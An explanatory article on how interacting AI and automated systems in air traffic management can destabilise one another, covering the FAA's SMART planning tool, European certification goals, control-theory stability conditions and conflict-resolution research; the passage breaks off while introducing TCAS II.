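# Robustness and stability of interacting AI systems in air traffic management

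## Air traffic management and the demand for robust and stable AI

Air traffic management (ATM) plans traffic flows, keeps aircraft apart and organises airspace. People do most of this work, using software that ranges from very old to new. Some of the newer software uses artificial intelligence, and many organisations build and run it, including government agencies, airlines, avionics makers and drone companies. When several such systems act on the same aircraft, each responds partly to what the others have just done. In 2020 the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership with industry for air traffic research, asked for validation and certification methods that would ensure "robustness and stability under all conditions" in a future where AI systems interact in this way.

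### Layers of traffic management

Flow planners work hours ahead, comparing the number of flights heading for a sector (a block of airspace that one small team of controllers handles) with the number the team can manage. Where demand is too high, they hold departures on the ground or reroute flights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, does this from a national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. In Europe, EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, does it together with national providers. Airlines also take part, since their dispatchers choose and file the routes. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency, airlines and other operators often plan with different data and on different timelines.

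Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation, which is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude. They look minutes ahead for conflicts, meaning predicted losses of separation, and change a route, speed or altitude in time to prevent them. The FAA employs most American controllers, while most European controllers work for national providers that buy their own equipment from their own suppliers.

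On-board collision avoidance operates in the last minute before a possible collision. The airline owns the unit, and an avionics company builds it to a common standard. When another aircraft comes dangerously near, the unit issues an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots follow even when a controller has just told them something else. They have little time to discuss it, because two airliners flying head-on close at roughly 15 nautical miles a minute, or five nautical miles in about 20 seconds.

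Decisions in one layer affect the inputs to the next. A reroute at noon determines which conflicts a controller faces at two o'clock, and the controller's solution determines which aircraft pass close enough to trigger their onboard equipment. New software may also blur the boundaries between layers. In April, The Air Current quoted US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy describing tools that would let a controller resolve a potential conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes. The earlier change can be smaller and cheaper, but it relies on a longer forecast. Some conflicts predicted two hours ahead would never happen even without intervention, because a flight leaves late or the wind shifts.

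### Where AI enters

In air traffic management, "AI" covers both trained models and computed optimisation, though official definitions vary in how much they cover. A trained model is a program containing many adjustable numbers. Developers feed it examples, such as past flights with their actual arrival times, and a procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit. In computed optimisation, engineers write down how aircraft move and what counts as a good outcome, and a computer works out the best choice for each situation.

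Either method can yield a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes. Engineers can also write a policy by hand ("if these two aircraft converge, send the higher one up"). Developers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The resulting policy depends on the traffic in the simulator, including how the other aircraft behaved. Developers can seldom tell how a trained model will act in different traffic by inspecting the numbers inside it, so they have to test it.

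| Use | What the software produces | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic prediction | A forecast of when flights reach a sector or runway and how busy it will be | Flow planners and supervisors |
| Conflict-resolution advice | A suggested heading, speed or altitude | A controller, who can reject it |
| Speech recognition | A text version of radio instructions, for filling in flight data or catching a wrong read-back | A controller, or another computer that takes the entry |
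| Remote-tower vision | Labels and alerts laid over camera pictures of an airport | A controller in another building |
| Drone separation | A new route or an avoiding manoeuvre | Often the drone itself, with no person in between |

The right-hand column matters most for safety because an advisory tool leaves a person between the software and the aircraft, while a system that acts does not. The two are not always clearly separate, however. A wrongly recognised altitude that goes straight into a flight-data system has an effect before anyone has considered it. A planner who accepts nearly every suggestion during a busy hour delays the process but adds little judgement.

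Air traffic management uses little AI today, and most of it is advisory. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country has a working tool like the FAA's new nationwide planning system (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*); EUROCONTROL is testing one, and several manufacturers are building prototypes. Narrower uses of machine learning, such as forecasting the routes flights will actually take, already exist in European control centres.

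### The FAA's SMART tool

The American system is called SMART, for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA announced the contract for it in a June press release, *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (FAA, 2026). Under the 12-year, $875 million contract, a startup will supply two connected products. The first, a new data backbone for the command centre, will replace an ageing flow-management system over five years, according to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*. The second is SMART, an enhancement within that backbone.

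SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity and propose changes to routes or schedules. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. The FAA began on 21 September 2026 with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres.

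The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, has said the AI does the computation and the human operator makes the decision.

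SMART's promised benefit is clearest in bad weather. Citing a government fact sheet, Ortutay and Funk explained that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often leave corridors that aircraft could safely use. SMART's forecasts are meant to let planners use those corridors, which seems a real improvement. But a narrow corridor also leaves less room for error if a forecast is wrong or several planners choose the same gap.

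The FAA has so far reported that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. Over the 50 days between launch and national expansion, 180 flights is fewer than four a day, which is a small sample for judging a national system. The averages also cover only the rerouted flights, not delay or workload in the sectors that received them, where one tool's reroutes could create problems for another tool.

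Critics in Congress have complained mainly about a lack of evidence. More than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had checked their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the agency had completed a formal safety-risk assessment and classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, a federal category that requires testing before deployment and an independent review. They had heard that front-line staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all.

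The lawmakers' letter cited decades of research showing that people over-rely on automated recommendations (automation bias), particularly when overworked, and the United States is short of controllers. The lawmakers asked whether a controller can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records such overrides. Without those records, it would be hard to tell whether human reviewers are catching bad recommendations or approving everything.

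The letter also described a 90-day evaluation that was to come before any national deployment, but the expansion came on day 50. In mid-September Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace", as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*. Pope noted that the FAA's announcement of the expansion did not address the questions about testing and training.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, calling SMART "largely untested" and asking for the validation data and the plans for handling an outage. In October they had requested an audit from the Government Accountability Office, citing among other things the risk that the software might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That risk depends on the kind of model SMART uses. Language models are known to invent facts, but a program that adds up expected flights per sector is much less likely to do so. The FAA's fact sheet mentions only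 "AI", so outsiders can't tell whether the concern applies. Representative Don Beyer, an early sceptic, was less worried after speaking with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool has no direct feed into the system controllers use. That is a good reason to discount failures in which faulty software corrupts the controllers' own equipment, but it does not rule out indirect effects. Every recommendation that a manager accepts changes the movement of aircraft, and every other tool that forecasts traffic then works with the altered flow.

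### What Europe asked for in 2020

SMART is a single advisory system whose output affects several people. SESAR wrote its 2020 research agenda for a future with more systems, and the agenda's requirement for AI has four parts.

Using AI in air traffic management calls for new methods of validation and certification. Validation means showing that a system does what its users need, and certification is an authority's formal finding that the system meets the rules. For conventional aviation software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test of that code. They cannot do this for a trained model, because no individual parameter in the model corresponds to a specific requirement.

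The methods must ensure robustness and stability under all conditions. Roughly, a system is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when circumstances differ from those its designers expected, and stable if a disturbance stays bounded or dies out as the interacting systems respond to it. Nobody can list every combination of traffic, weather and equipment failure, let alone test it, so "all conditions" cannot be taken literally. A usable requirement specifies the operating conditions under which it is supposed to hold. The American lawmakers who asked about storms, bad data and outages were in effect requesting a list of those conditions.

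The agenda then places these demands in an environment where many AI algorithms form a system of systems, in which separately built and managed systems jointly produce the service. This changes who can supply the evidence. A manufacturer can test its own product thoroughly, but it does not usually have its competitors' current software and is even less likely to have later versions.

The approach must also be human-centred, so that people understand what the software is doing and keep authority over it. A clear display and a way to reject advice might be enough for one tool, but a controller who uses five and sees an odd traffic pattern also needs to know which tool caused it.

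CORDIS's *Fast Track Innovation and Uptake Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a European research call from 2022, repeats the phrase "robustness and stability under all conditions" and extends it to AI on the ground and in the air, including automation at level 4. At that level on SESAR's scale of 0 to 5, software can initiate most actions itself. The call lists possible methods, including explainability, learning assurance (evidence about the data and the training process), formal methods (mathematical proof), testing, licensing and experience in service. It also covers assurance for online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself in use and so drifts from the approved version.

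Europe's 2025 ATM Master Plan plans for busier airspace. SESAR JU's *Development priorities* sets out 12 priorities linked to its research agenda and adds demands not foreseen in earlier plans, such as air taxis and traffic at very high altitudes. One priority is specifically for drone services. SESAR JU's *Industrial research priorities* include detecting and resolving conflicts in flight, an interface with air traffic control, and fairness in strategic deconfliction (deciding before take-off whose flight plan gives way). According to SESAR JU's *Mapping development priorities against SRIA flagships*, airliners and other crewed aircraft may also use the drone services, so software built for drones would share decisions with the systems that handle ordinary traffic.

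Elsewhere SESAR JU describes the goal as highly automated systems with "numerous actors interacting with each other seamlessly", but it gives no test for whether a system achieves this. The plan's own grading of research suggests that such a test may be far off. It places research for the drone services in a stage that covers levels 2 to 6 on the usual nine-level scale of technology readiness, and research to help shape the future regulatory framework in a stage that covers levels 1 and 2.

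### Why approving each system leaves a question open

Suppose two neighbouring sectors can each take 40 flights an hour, and the forecast for three o'clock shows 48 in the northern sector and 30 in the southern one. A national flow tool recommends moving eight flights south, which would leave 40 and 38, within both limits. An airline's planning tool, working from the same forecast, also moves eight flights south. (Airlines do use predictive planning software; Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) presented one carrier as a preview of the FAA's plan.) Sixteen flights move, leaving 32 in the northern sector and 46 in the southern one, six over its limit. Each tool would have passed a test on recorded traffic, because the recordings contained no second tool making the same correction.

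At the next update, both tools detect that the southern sector is six flights over its limit, and each sends six back, leaving 44 flights in the other sector and 34 in the southern. Each tool then moves four flights in the next correction and two in the one after, and the traffic settles at 40 and 38. By then crews and controllers have dealt with 40 route changes where eight would have been enough. If a third tool follows the same rule, the traffic does not settle, even though the code of the first two is unchanged. The overload grows from eight flights to 14 and then to 26.

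Real planners would probably notice long before that. The FAA intends SMART's shared picture to help the agency, airlines and other operators agree on routes and departure times. If every tool took account of the agreed plan before proposing a change, the double correction would disappear. But whether they all do so, and how quickly, depends on how the tools are set up to work together, and approving either tool alone does not check that.

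## What robustness and stability mean when systems interact

In the two-sector example, the overload came from two reasonable corrections arriving together, although neither tool malfunctioned. Testing for such overloads requires a definition of stability that covers several systems. Engineers use "stability" for at least four properties, and European guidance on AI in aviation defines only two, both of which concern a single model.

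### Four properties called stability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has published a concept paper on machine learning that includes a glossary. There, stability of the model means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are the model's outputs, and the double bars measure the size of a difference. Whenever the inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs must differ by less than ε. A developer might require that moving an aircraft's reported position by 50 metres never changes the advised heading by more than two degrees. How strict the definition is depends on the values chosen for δ and ε. An avoidance tool can't meet a strict version everywhere. If two aircraft are exactly head-on, the tool must send one of them left or right, and somewhere near that point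 a tiny change in position has to switch the advice from one direction to the other.

Stability of the learning algorithm means that the training procedure produces similar models from similar data. EASA defines this only in words, but a simple formula would be

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ η for every input x,

where f is the model trained on one set of flights, g is the model that the same procedure produces after someone swaps a few of those flights, and η is the largest disagreement allowed. A developer can check this by leaving out a random week of recordings, training again and comparing the two models' advice. If they often disagree, tests of this year's version give little assurance about next year's.

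The remaining two properties belong to groups of systems. A loop of systems is stable if it returns to normal after a disturbance. Let x(t) be the deviation from the plan at time t, and let u stand for disturbances from outside, such as storms and late departures. Control theorists often use this condition:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |u|)

The β term depends on the initial deviation and shrinks to zero over time. The γ term depends only on the size of the continuing disturbance. The effect of an old disturbance therefore dies out, and a continuing one causes a limited deviation. Eduardo Sontag introduced this condition, called input-to-state stability, in 1989. According to Mironchenko's *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024), it has become the dominant approach to stability in nonlinear control.

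Flow stability concerns traffic that keeps arriving. Number the aircraft in order of arrival, and let dₙ be the distance by which the nth aircraft must leave its intended path to avoid the others. The flow is stable if every conflict has a solution and there is a single limit D such that

|dₙ| ≤ D for every n,

however many aircraft arrive. If the thousandth aircraft has to deviate further than the hundredth, and the ten-thousandth further still, the flow is unstable even if no two aircraft ever come too close.

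EASA's glossary covers the stability of models and learning algorithms, but not of loops or flows. Its broader definition of robustness requires a system to perform as well as it should "under all foreseeable conditions". For the machine-learning part of a system, EASA divides robustness into generalisation, meaning good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, and robustness in adverse conditions, which include rare cases, unfamiliar data and inputs designed by an attacker. In principle, a group of interacting tools could count as a "system" under the broader definition. But EASA also describes a system as a defined combination of parts, and when an airline, a flow manager and a drone operator each buy their own software, nobody has defined the combination.

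### Safety and progress

Safety means that nothing bad happens, which here means that no two aircraft lose separation. Progress means that every flight eventually gets through. Grounding every aircraft would ensure safety but prevent any progress. If aircraft all flew straight to their destinations and ignored one another, they would make progress but could collide.

A loop of systems can be stable and still be unsafe or unfair. The number of flights in a sector may settle at its planned value while two of those flights pass too close together, or while one operator's flights always wait for everyone else's. In a livelock, drones keep giving way to each other and none gets past, yet a test that checks only separation would record a success.

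The two goals also need different tests. A recording can prove a safety failure by showing the moment when separation was lost, but no finite recording can prove that a flight would never have arrived. A progress requirement can therefore be tested only if it includes a deadline, such as every flight leaving the sector within ten minutes of its planned time.

### Two planning tools in a loop

Suppose a flow-management tool and an airline's planning tool both assign flights to a western route. One day the flow tool sends 100 more flights west than planned. The airline's tool treats this as a sign that the route is open and adds a flights of its own for every extra flight it detects. The flow tool then registers that the route is filling up and compensates, setting its own allocation below the plan by b flights for every flight the airline added. If x(t) is the flow tool's deviation from its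 plan in round t, then

x(t+1) = −ab·x(t)

The minus sign appears because the first tool follows the second tool's change while the second counteracts the first's, so the deviation alternates between too many flights and too few.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the airline adds 80 flights and the flow tool goes 72 below its plan. In the next round it is 52 above, then 37 below, and the disturbance fades. With a = 1.2 and the same b, the deviation grows from 100 to 108 and then to 117, roughly doubling every nine rounds. In reality, the number of flights available to move would limit this growth, and traffic would end up swinging between a crowded route and an empty one.

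The flow tool is identical in both cases. Its makers could test it for years against an airline tool with a = 0.8, and those tests would not show what happens after the airline installs an update with a = 1.2. The updated airline tool could also pass a test of EASA's model stability. If its input changes by less than 10 flights, its output changes by less than 12, so it meets the definition with δ = 10 and ε = 12. The loop's stability depends on how much each tool amplifies a change and whether the other tool's response compensates.

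### The small-gain theorem

Control theorists call this amplification a gain. George Zames proved an early version of the small-gain theorem in 1966, and Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly published a widely used nonlinear version in 1994. The theorem applies to two systems that are each input-to-state stable. Let γ₁₂ be the gain with which the first system responds to the second, and γ₂₁ the gain with which the second responds to the first. If a change of any size r always comes back smaller after going once round the loop,

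γ₁₂(γ₂₁(r)) < r for every r > 0,

with a little margin to spare, then the combined system is input-to-state stable too. When the gains are simple multipliers, the condition becomes γ₁₂·γ₂₁ < 1. For the planning tools this means ab < 1, which holds for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and fails for 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

The requirement that each system be input-to-state stable is stronger than it may look. Mironchenko gives an example of two systems that both settle down when left alone:

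ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂·x₁²
ẋ₂ = −x₂

(The dot means the rate of change.) If x₂ is zero, x₁ decays to zero, and x₂ decays in any case. But if they start at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, x₁ goes to infinity in just over half a unit of time, before x₂ has died away. The first system is stable when undisturbed, but a temporary disturbance from the second can make it diverge, even with no feedback from the first to the second. A tool that performs well on quiet recorded traffic might have the same weakness, so its makers would have to measure its response to disturbances of every size in the claimed range.

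The theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, but a loop that fails it may still be stable, because a gain measures the size of a response and not its direction or timing. For example, the pair with a = 1.2 and b = 0.9 fails the condition but is stable if both tools update at the same time and move only halfway towards their targets at each update. Their gains are unchanged, since each tool would still reach the same target if the other held still, yet a deviation of 100 flights shrinks to 27 after four updates and to about 7 after eight. A regulator who insisted on the small-gain condition would reject this safe combination, though without that condition the regulator would need some other argument for stability.

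With more than two systems, checking each pair is not enough. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the theorem to any finite number of systems by arranging the gains in a matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the gain with which system i responds to system j. If the gains are simple multipliers, the network is stable when the spectral radius of the matrix is below one. (The spectral radius is the factor by which deviations grow or shrink in the long run if one applies the matrix again and again.)

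Suppose three tools each respond to each of the other two with a gain of 0.6. Every pair passes, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is below 1. But each tool receives two inputs, so the spectral radius for all three is 1.2. If all the responses push in the same direction, the deviation grows by 20% at every update. With gains of 0.4, the spectral radius would be 0.8 and the three tools would pass, but adding a fourth tool of the same kind would raise it to 1.2. A certificate for the first three would therefore stop being valid once another supplier connected a fourth.

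In practice, the gains are hard to obtain. An engineer can work them out from a simple written rule, but a trained model may respond weakly to most inputs and very strongly to a few. Suppliers would also have to disclose their gains to someone and keep them within the declared limits after every update.

### How one conflict causes another

The same reasoning applies to aircraft avoiding each other. Suppose flights A and B are on course to pass too close together, and A turns right. The turn solves the conflict but puts A on a path towards C, which it would otherwise have passed at a safe distance. C turns too and meets D. Researchers call this the domino effect, and since 2000 they have measured it by simulating identical traffic twice, once with conflict resolution switched off and once with it on. The domino-effect parameter is

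DEP = (conflicts with resolution ÷ conflicts without resolution) − 1

If aircraft would have had 100 conflicts on their original paths, and manoeuvring prevents 20 of those but creates 50 others, the total rises to 130 and the parameter is 0.3. The parameter is based on predicted losses of separation, not actual ones, so it can be high even when no aircraft lose separation, as long as every new conflict is also resolved. It can also be near zero despite a lot of disruption, if manoeuvring creates about as many conflicts as it prevents. Nobody can measure it in live traffic, because that would require switching off conflict resolution.

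Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, derived how the parameter depends on the density of traffic. They considered aircraft that separate themselves without a controller. Let r be the number of conflicts an aircraft meets per nautical mile, L the length of its flight, and k the extra distance it has to search for conflicts after each manoeuvre, because a new heading means new airspace ahead. The number of conflicts C on one flight then satisfies

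C = (L + k·C)·r, which gives C = L·r ÷ (1 − k·r)

Without resolution, the flight would have had L·r conflicts. Each of those leads to k·r more, and each of these to another k·r, and so on. The product k·r therefore works like the gain of a loop, and the chain dies out only if k·r is below one.

An aircraft flying at 500 knots and searching five minutes ahead scans about 42 nautical miles, which is most of k. Suppose it meets one conflict every 210 nautical miles, so that k·r is 0.2. On a flight of 420 nautical miles it would then have 2.5 conflicts instead of 2. If traffic density doubles, r doubles with it, and the flight has 6.7 conflicts instead of 4. With four times the original density it has 40 instead of 8. The formula Sunil and colleagues used is

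DEP ≈ ρ ÷ (ρ* − ρ),

where ρ is the density and ρ* the density at which k·r reaches one. They treat ρ* as the theoretical capacity of the airspace. At half that capacity each original conflict causes one extra, and at 90% it causes nine. A trial in light traffic would give little warning of this.

*CAMDA* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2018) extended the method to climbing and descending traffic and compared its predictions with simulations of up to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. The upper airspace over the Netherlands reached a density of 32 at its busiest in 2017. One experiment covered more than 850,000 simulated flights. The predicted curve fitted well, but it assumed that an aircraft meets the same number of conflicts per mile whether or not others are manoeuvring. This was roughly true up to a density of about 40 aircraft, above which the manoeuvres themselves began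 to raise the rate. Sunil and colleagues judged the effect on their capacity estimates to be small.

In these simulations, allowing only vertical manoeuvres cut the theoretical capacity to a third, even though climbing or descending looks like the easier way out of a conflict: aircraft in the main set-up need only 500 feet of vertical separation, against 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. Cruising aircraft are packed much more tightly in height than sideways, so a vertical move is more likely to create a conflict with another aircraft. A tool that picks the easiest manoeuvre for its own aircraft could easily choose the one that causes most trouble for the rest.

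Sunil and colleagues describe the critical density as the point at which every aircraft would manoeuvre continually without ever reaching its destination. Aircraft could stop making progress in this way before any loss of separation. Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that society would not accept this limit as a definition of practical capacity. Their aircraft all used one hand-written avoidance rule, under which both aircraft in a conflict share the manoeuvre equally. If aircraft in the same airspace used different rules, k would depend on the mixture, and no single manufacturer could calculate it.

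### What the proofs about crossing flows cover

Simulations can suggest that deviations stay within a limit, but they can't cover an endless stream of aircraft. Mao, Feron and Bilimoria (2001) proved such a limit for two crossing streams in *Stability and performance of intersecting aircraft flows under decentralized conflict avoidance rules*. The details are in Mao's MIT master's thesis, *Stability and Performance of Intersecting Aircraft Flows under Decentralized Conflict Resolution* (2000).

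All aircraft in the model fly at the same height and speed, in two straight streams, with at least d = 5 nautical miles between neighbours in a stream. On entering a circular zone around the crossing point, each aircraft makes one sideways move and then flies straight on. It chooses the smallest move that avoids all aircraft that have already moved, whose paths it knows, and ignores those that have yet to decide. Mao calls the system stable if all conflicts get resolved and the deviations stay bounded. Since the aircraft never slow down or turn back, this definition includes both safety and progress.

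For streams that cross at a right angle, no aircraft ever has to move more than √2·d, or 7.1 nautical miles. The proof is by contradiction. Each aircraft blocks a diagonal strip of airspace for the other stream. Crossing traffic already avoids that strip, so later aircraft in the same stream can fly in it safely. Suppose a new eastbound aircraft can find no free position within the limit. Then it cannot reach the strip of any earlier eastbound aircraft, so a region to one side must be empty of eastbound traffic. Yet some southbound aircraft must be blocking the far edge of that region, which means it moved a long way off its own path. With no eastbound traffic there, a smaller move would have been enough, which contradicts the rule that each aircraft makes the smallest move possible.

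The limit cannot be lowered, because if two aircraft arrive at the same moment, the first to decide makes no move and the second has to move exactly 7.1 nautical miles. In a simulation of 500 aircraft with random gaps of 5 to 15 nautical miles, the average move was 2.7 nautical miles. With gaps of 5 to 10 nautical miles, the average rose to 3.3 and the largest move stayed at 7.1.

For streams that meet at an angle θ, the limit becomes d ÷ |sin(θ/2)|. Mao also examined three streams instead of two, and aircraft that react at different distances from the crossing.

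| Traffic | Largest sideways move (nautical miles) | Does a limit exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams at 90° | 7.1 | Yes, proved |
| Two streams at 30° | 19.3 | Yes, proved |
| Two streams at 150° | 5.2 | Yes, proved |
| Two streams at 90°, one reacting 15 nautical miles later | 22.1 for the late stream | Yes, proved |
| Three streams 120° apart, gaps of 10 | 34.6 among the first 240 aircraft | Unknown |
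| Three streams 120° apart, gaps of 5 | Grows with each arrival | No |

The case with a late-reacting stream is the closest this work comes to testing a mix of different products. Both streams use the same rule, but one applies it 15 nautical miles nearer the crossing, as aircraft with shorter-range equipment might. The system remains stable, but the late stream bears nearly all the burden, with moves of up to 22.1 nautical miles, compared with 5 for the other stream.

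The three-stream results are more worrying. Three streams with gaps of 10 nautical miles bring in fewer aircraft per hour than two streams with gaps of 5, yet the deviations are much larger and show no regular pattern. With three streams and gaps of 5, Mao showed that each successive aircraft in a stream has to move further than the last. Aircraft in two streams form groups that fly in each other's shadow, but an aircraft facing traffic from two other directions can seldom find a position sheltered from both. A guarantee for two streams therefore does not extend to three, even when every aircraft follows the same rule perfectly.

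Later work relaxed some assumptions. *Stability of intersecting aircraft flows using heading change maneuvers for conflict avoidance* (2002) replaced the sideways jump with a change of heading, which is closer to how aircraft fly, and showed that the manoeuvres stay bounded. Hand, Mao and Feron (2010), in *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes*, let aircraft enter anywhere across a band instead of along a single line. If the band extends 10 nautical miles either side of its centre, aircraft may end up as far as 17 nautical miles from the centre on one side and 37 on the other, although most stayed within the original band in simulations. Dallal (2017), in *Safety and Convergence Analysis of Intersecting Aircraft Flows under Decentralized Collision Avoidance*, proposed a cooperative rule for two streams and proved that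 all aircraft reach conflict-free paths within a bounded time, even when one manoeuvre causes another conflict.

These extensions still concern two streams, and their guarantees depend on how the aircraft choose their manoeuvres. The original proof, for example, reaches its contradiction only because every aircraft makes the smallest possible move. If some aircraft used a trained policy that occasionally made a larger move than necessary, the proof would no longer hold. The traffic might still be stable, but showing this would require a different proof. Mao notes that the analysis does not cover robustness or aircraft that misbehave.

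### Retraining on altered traffic

The loops described so far run over minutes or hours, but a slower one runs from one software version to the next. Developers can rule out online learning by freezing a model before release, which EASA calls offline learning. Freezing removes the fast loop but not the slow one, because developers will eventually train a new version on recent recordings of traffic that the old version and other companies' tools have already altered.

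In a hypothetical sector, the limit is 40 flights an hour and natural demand is 50. The first version of a forecasting model correctly predicts 50, so planners move 10 flights elsewhere and the recordings show 40. Developers train the second version on those recordings, and it predicts 40, so planners move no flights and 50 arrive. The third version, trained on that period, predicts 50 again. Each version matches its training data, but the sector is overloaded whenever an even-numbered version is in use.

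Blending old and new data stops the swings but leaves the sector permanently over its limit. If the developers give equal weight to the last forecast and the latest recordings, the second version predicts 45. Planners move five flights, 45 turn up, and the forecast is exactly right. Every later version will also predict 45, so the model will remain perfectly accurate while the sector stays five flights over its limit.

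This simplified, hypothetical example shows why checking a retrained model against recent traffic can mislead. A stable learning algorithm would not help, because stability concerns small, arbitrary changes in the data, and here the whole data set shifts systematically. A better remedy is to log every intervention and train the model on what demand would have been without it. Developers can do this for their own tools mostly by keeping records, but to account for interventions by other developers' tools, they need those logs too.

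When two developers take turns retraining their products, each on traffic that the other's product has altered, they form a loop like the one between the two planning tools, but with months between rounds instead of hours. Training several policies at once in a simulator speeds up this process, because each policy learns from the others' latest behaviour. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated, among other questions, whether such training settles at all for delivery drones.

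### Making "all conditions" testable

EASA's definition of robustness covers all foreseeable conditions, rather than the "all conditions" in Europe's research agenda, and its glossary provides most of what is needed to make the definition testable. An AI-based system's operational domain is the set of operating conditions under which it should work as intended. Drawing on existing aircraft rules, EASA includes "normal, non-normal, and emergency conditions" in this domain. For the machine-learning part, developers must describe the operational design domain in more detail, listing the parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them, such as a lower traffic limit in strong winds.

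For interacting systems, the list also has to include the other systems: which tools are running, in which versions, how strongly they respond and how old their data may be. Each set of conditions then needs a required behaviour that a tester can check. For the two planning tools, a requirement might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

| Conditions | Stated range | Required behaviour |
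|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up to 40 flights an hour per sector; two known tools; data under five minutes old | A deviation of 10 flights falls below 2 within four updates; no flight changes route more than twice |
| Abnormal | A storm closes half a sector; one tool's data are 15 minutes old | Deviations stay below 15 flights; every flight has a workable route within 20 minutes |
| Faulted | One tool stops or keeps repeating its last output | The other tool ignores it within two updates; demand stays at a level controllers can handle unaided |
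| Outside the range | An unknown third tool; demand above the stated limit | Both tools stop proposing changes within one update and alert a human planner |

The table combines several of the properties above. Falling below two flights within four updates is loop stability with a deadline, and the limits on route changes and waiting times are progress requirements. Separation has to hold in every row. The faulted row concerns what EASA calls resilience, the ability to keep operating after an error or fault. A system that leaves its stated range can't be expected to perform normally, so the last row requires much less performance than the first, but the system should still stop making things worse.

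A requirement for behaviour outside the range only works if the system, or someone watching it, can tell when the system has left that range. This is difficult with what EASA's glossary calls a novelty, which is data that lies within every stated range but would have counted as outside if the developers had listed one more parameter. Traffic altered by a new tool fits this definition well, because the number of flights, the weather and the aircraft types may all look ordinary when only the reason the flights are there has changed.

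People can miss such situations too. De Santis, Di Benedetto and Pola analysed a proposed European procedure for traffic around an airport, using a model that combines equations for aircraft motion with step-by-step rules for how pilots and controllers behave. They studied each participant separately and then combined them, because interaction can produce unsafe situations that do not show up in any participant alone. Their scenario had 25 participants and more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations of states, far too many to test one by one. They found that the procedure could reach safety-critical states that neither the pilots nor the controllers could detect, and they proposed changes to remove the problem. The procedure involved no trained models, but the same check applies to the last row of the table. Before anyone relies on a handover to a human planner, they need to show that each way of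 leaving the range produces a signal that a tool or a person can recognise in time.

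## How collision-avoidance systems react to each other

On-board collision avoidance units have reacted to one another since the early 1990s, while planning tools that do so are still rare. When two aircraft come too close, their units have only seconds to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Stroeve's *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) cites a EUROCONTROL estimate that pilots in the core of European airspace receive an instruction from these units about 3.4 times a day, or once in 7,259 flight hours.

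Airliners use TCAS II, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, and a version for remotely piloted drones, ACAS Xu, look up their advice in tables computed in advance. Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems*, simulated all three at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The results give some idea of whether the systems interact differently when computed tables replace handwritten rules.

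### Written rules in TCAS II

TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radios that reply automatically to a signal. It calculates distance from the time a reply takes and gets the other aircraft's altitude from the reply itself. Its antenna also measures direction, but with errors that often exceed 10 degrees, so TCAS II gives only vertical instructions.

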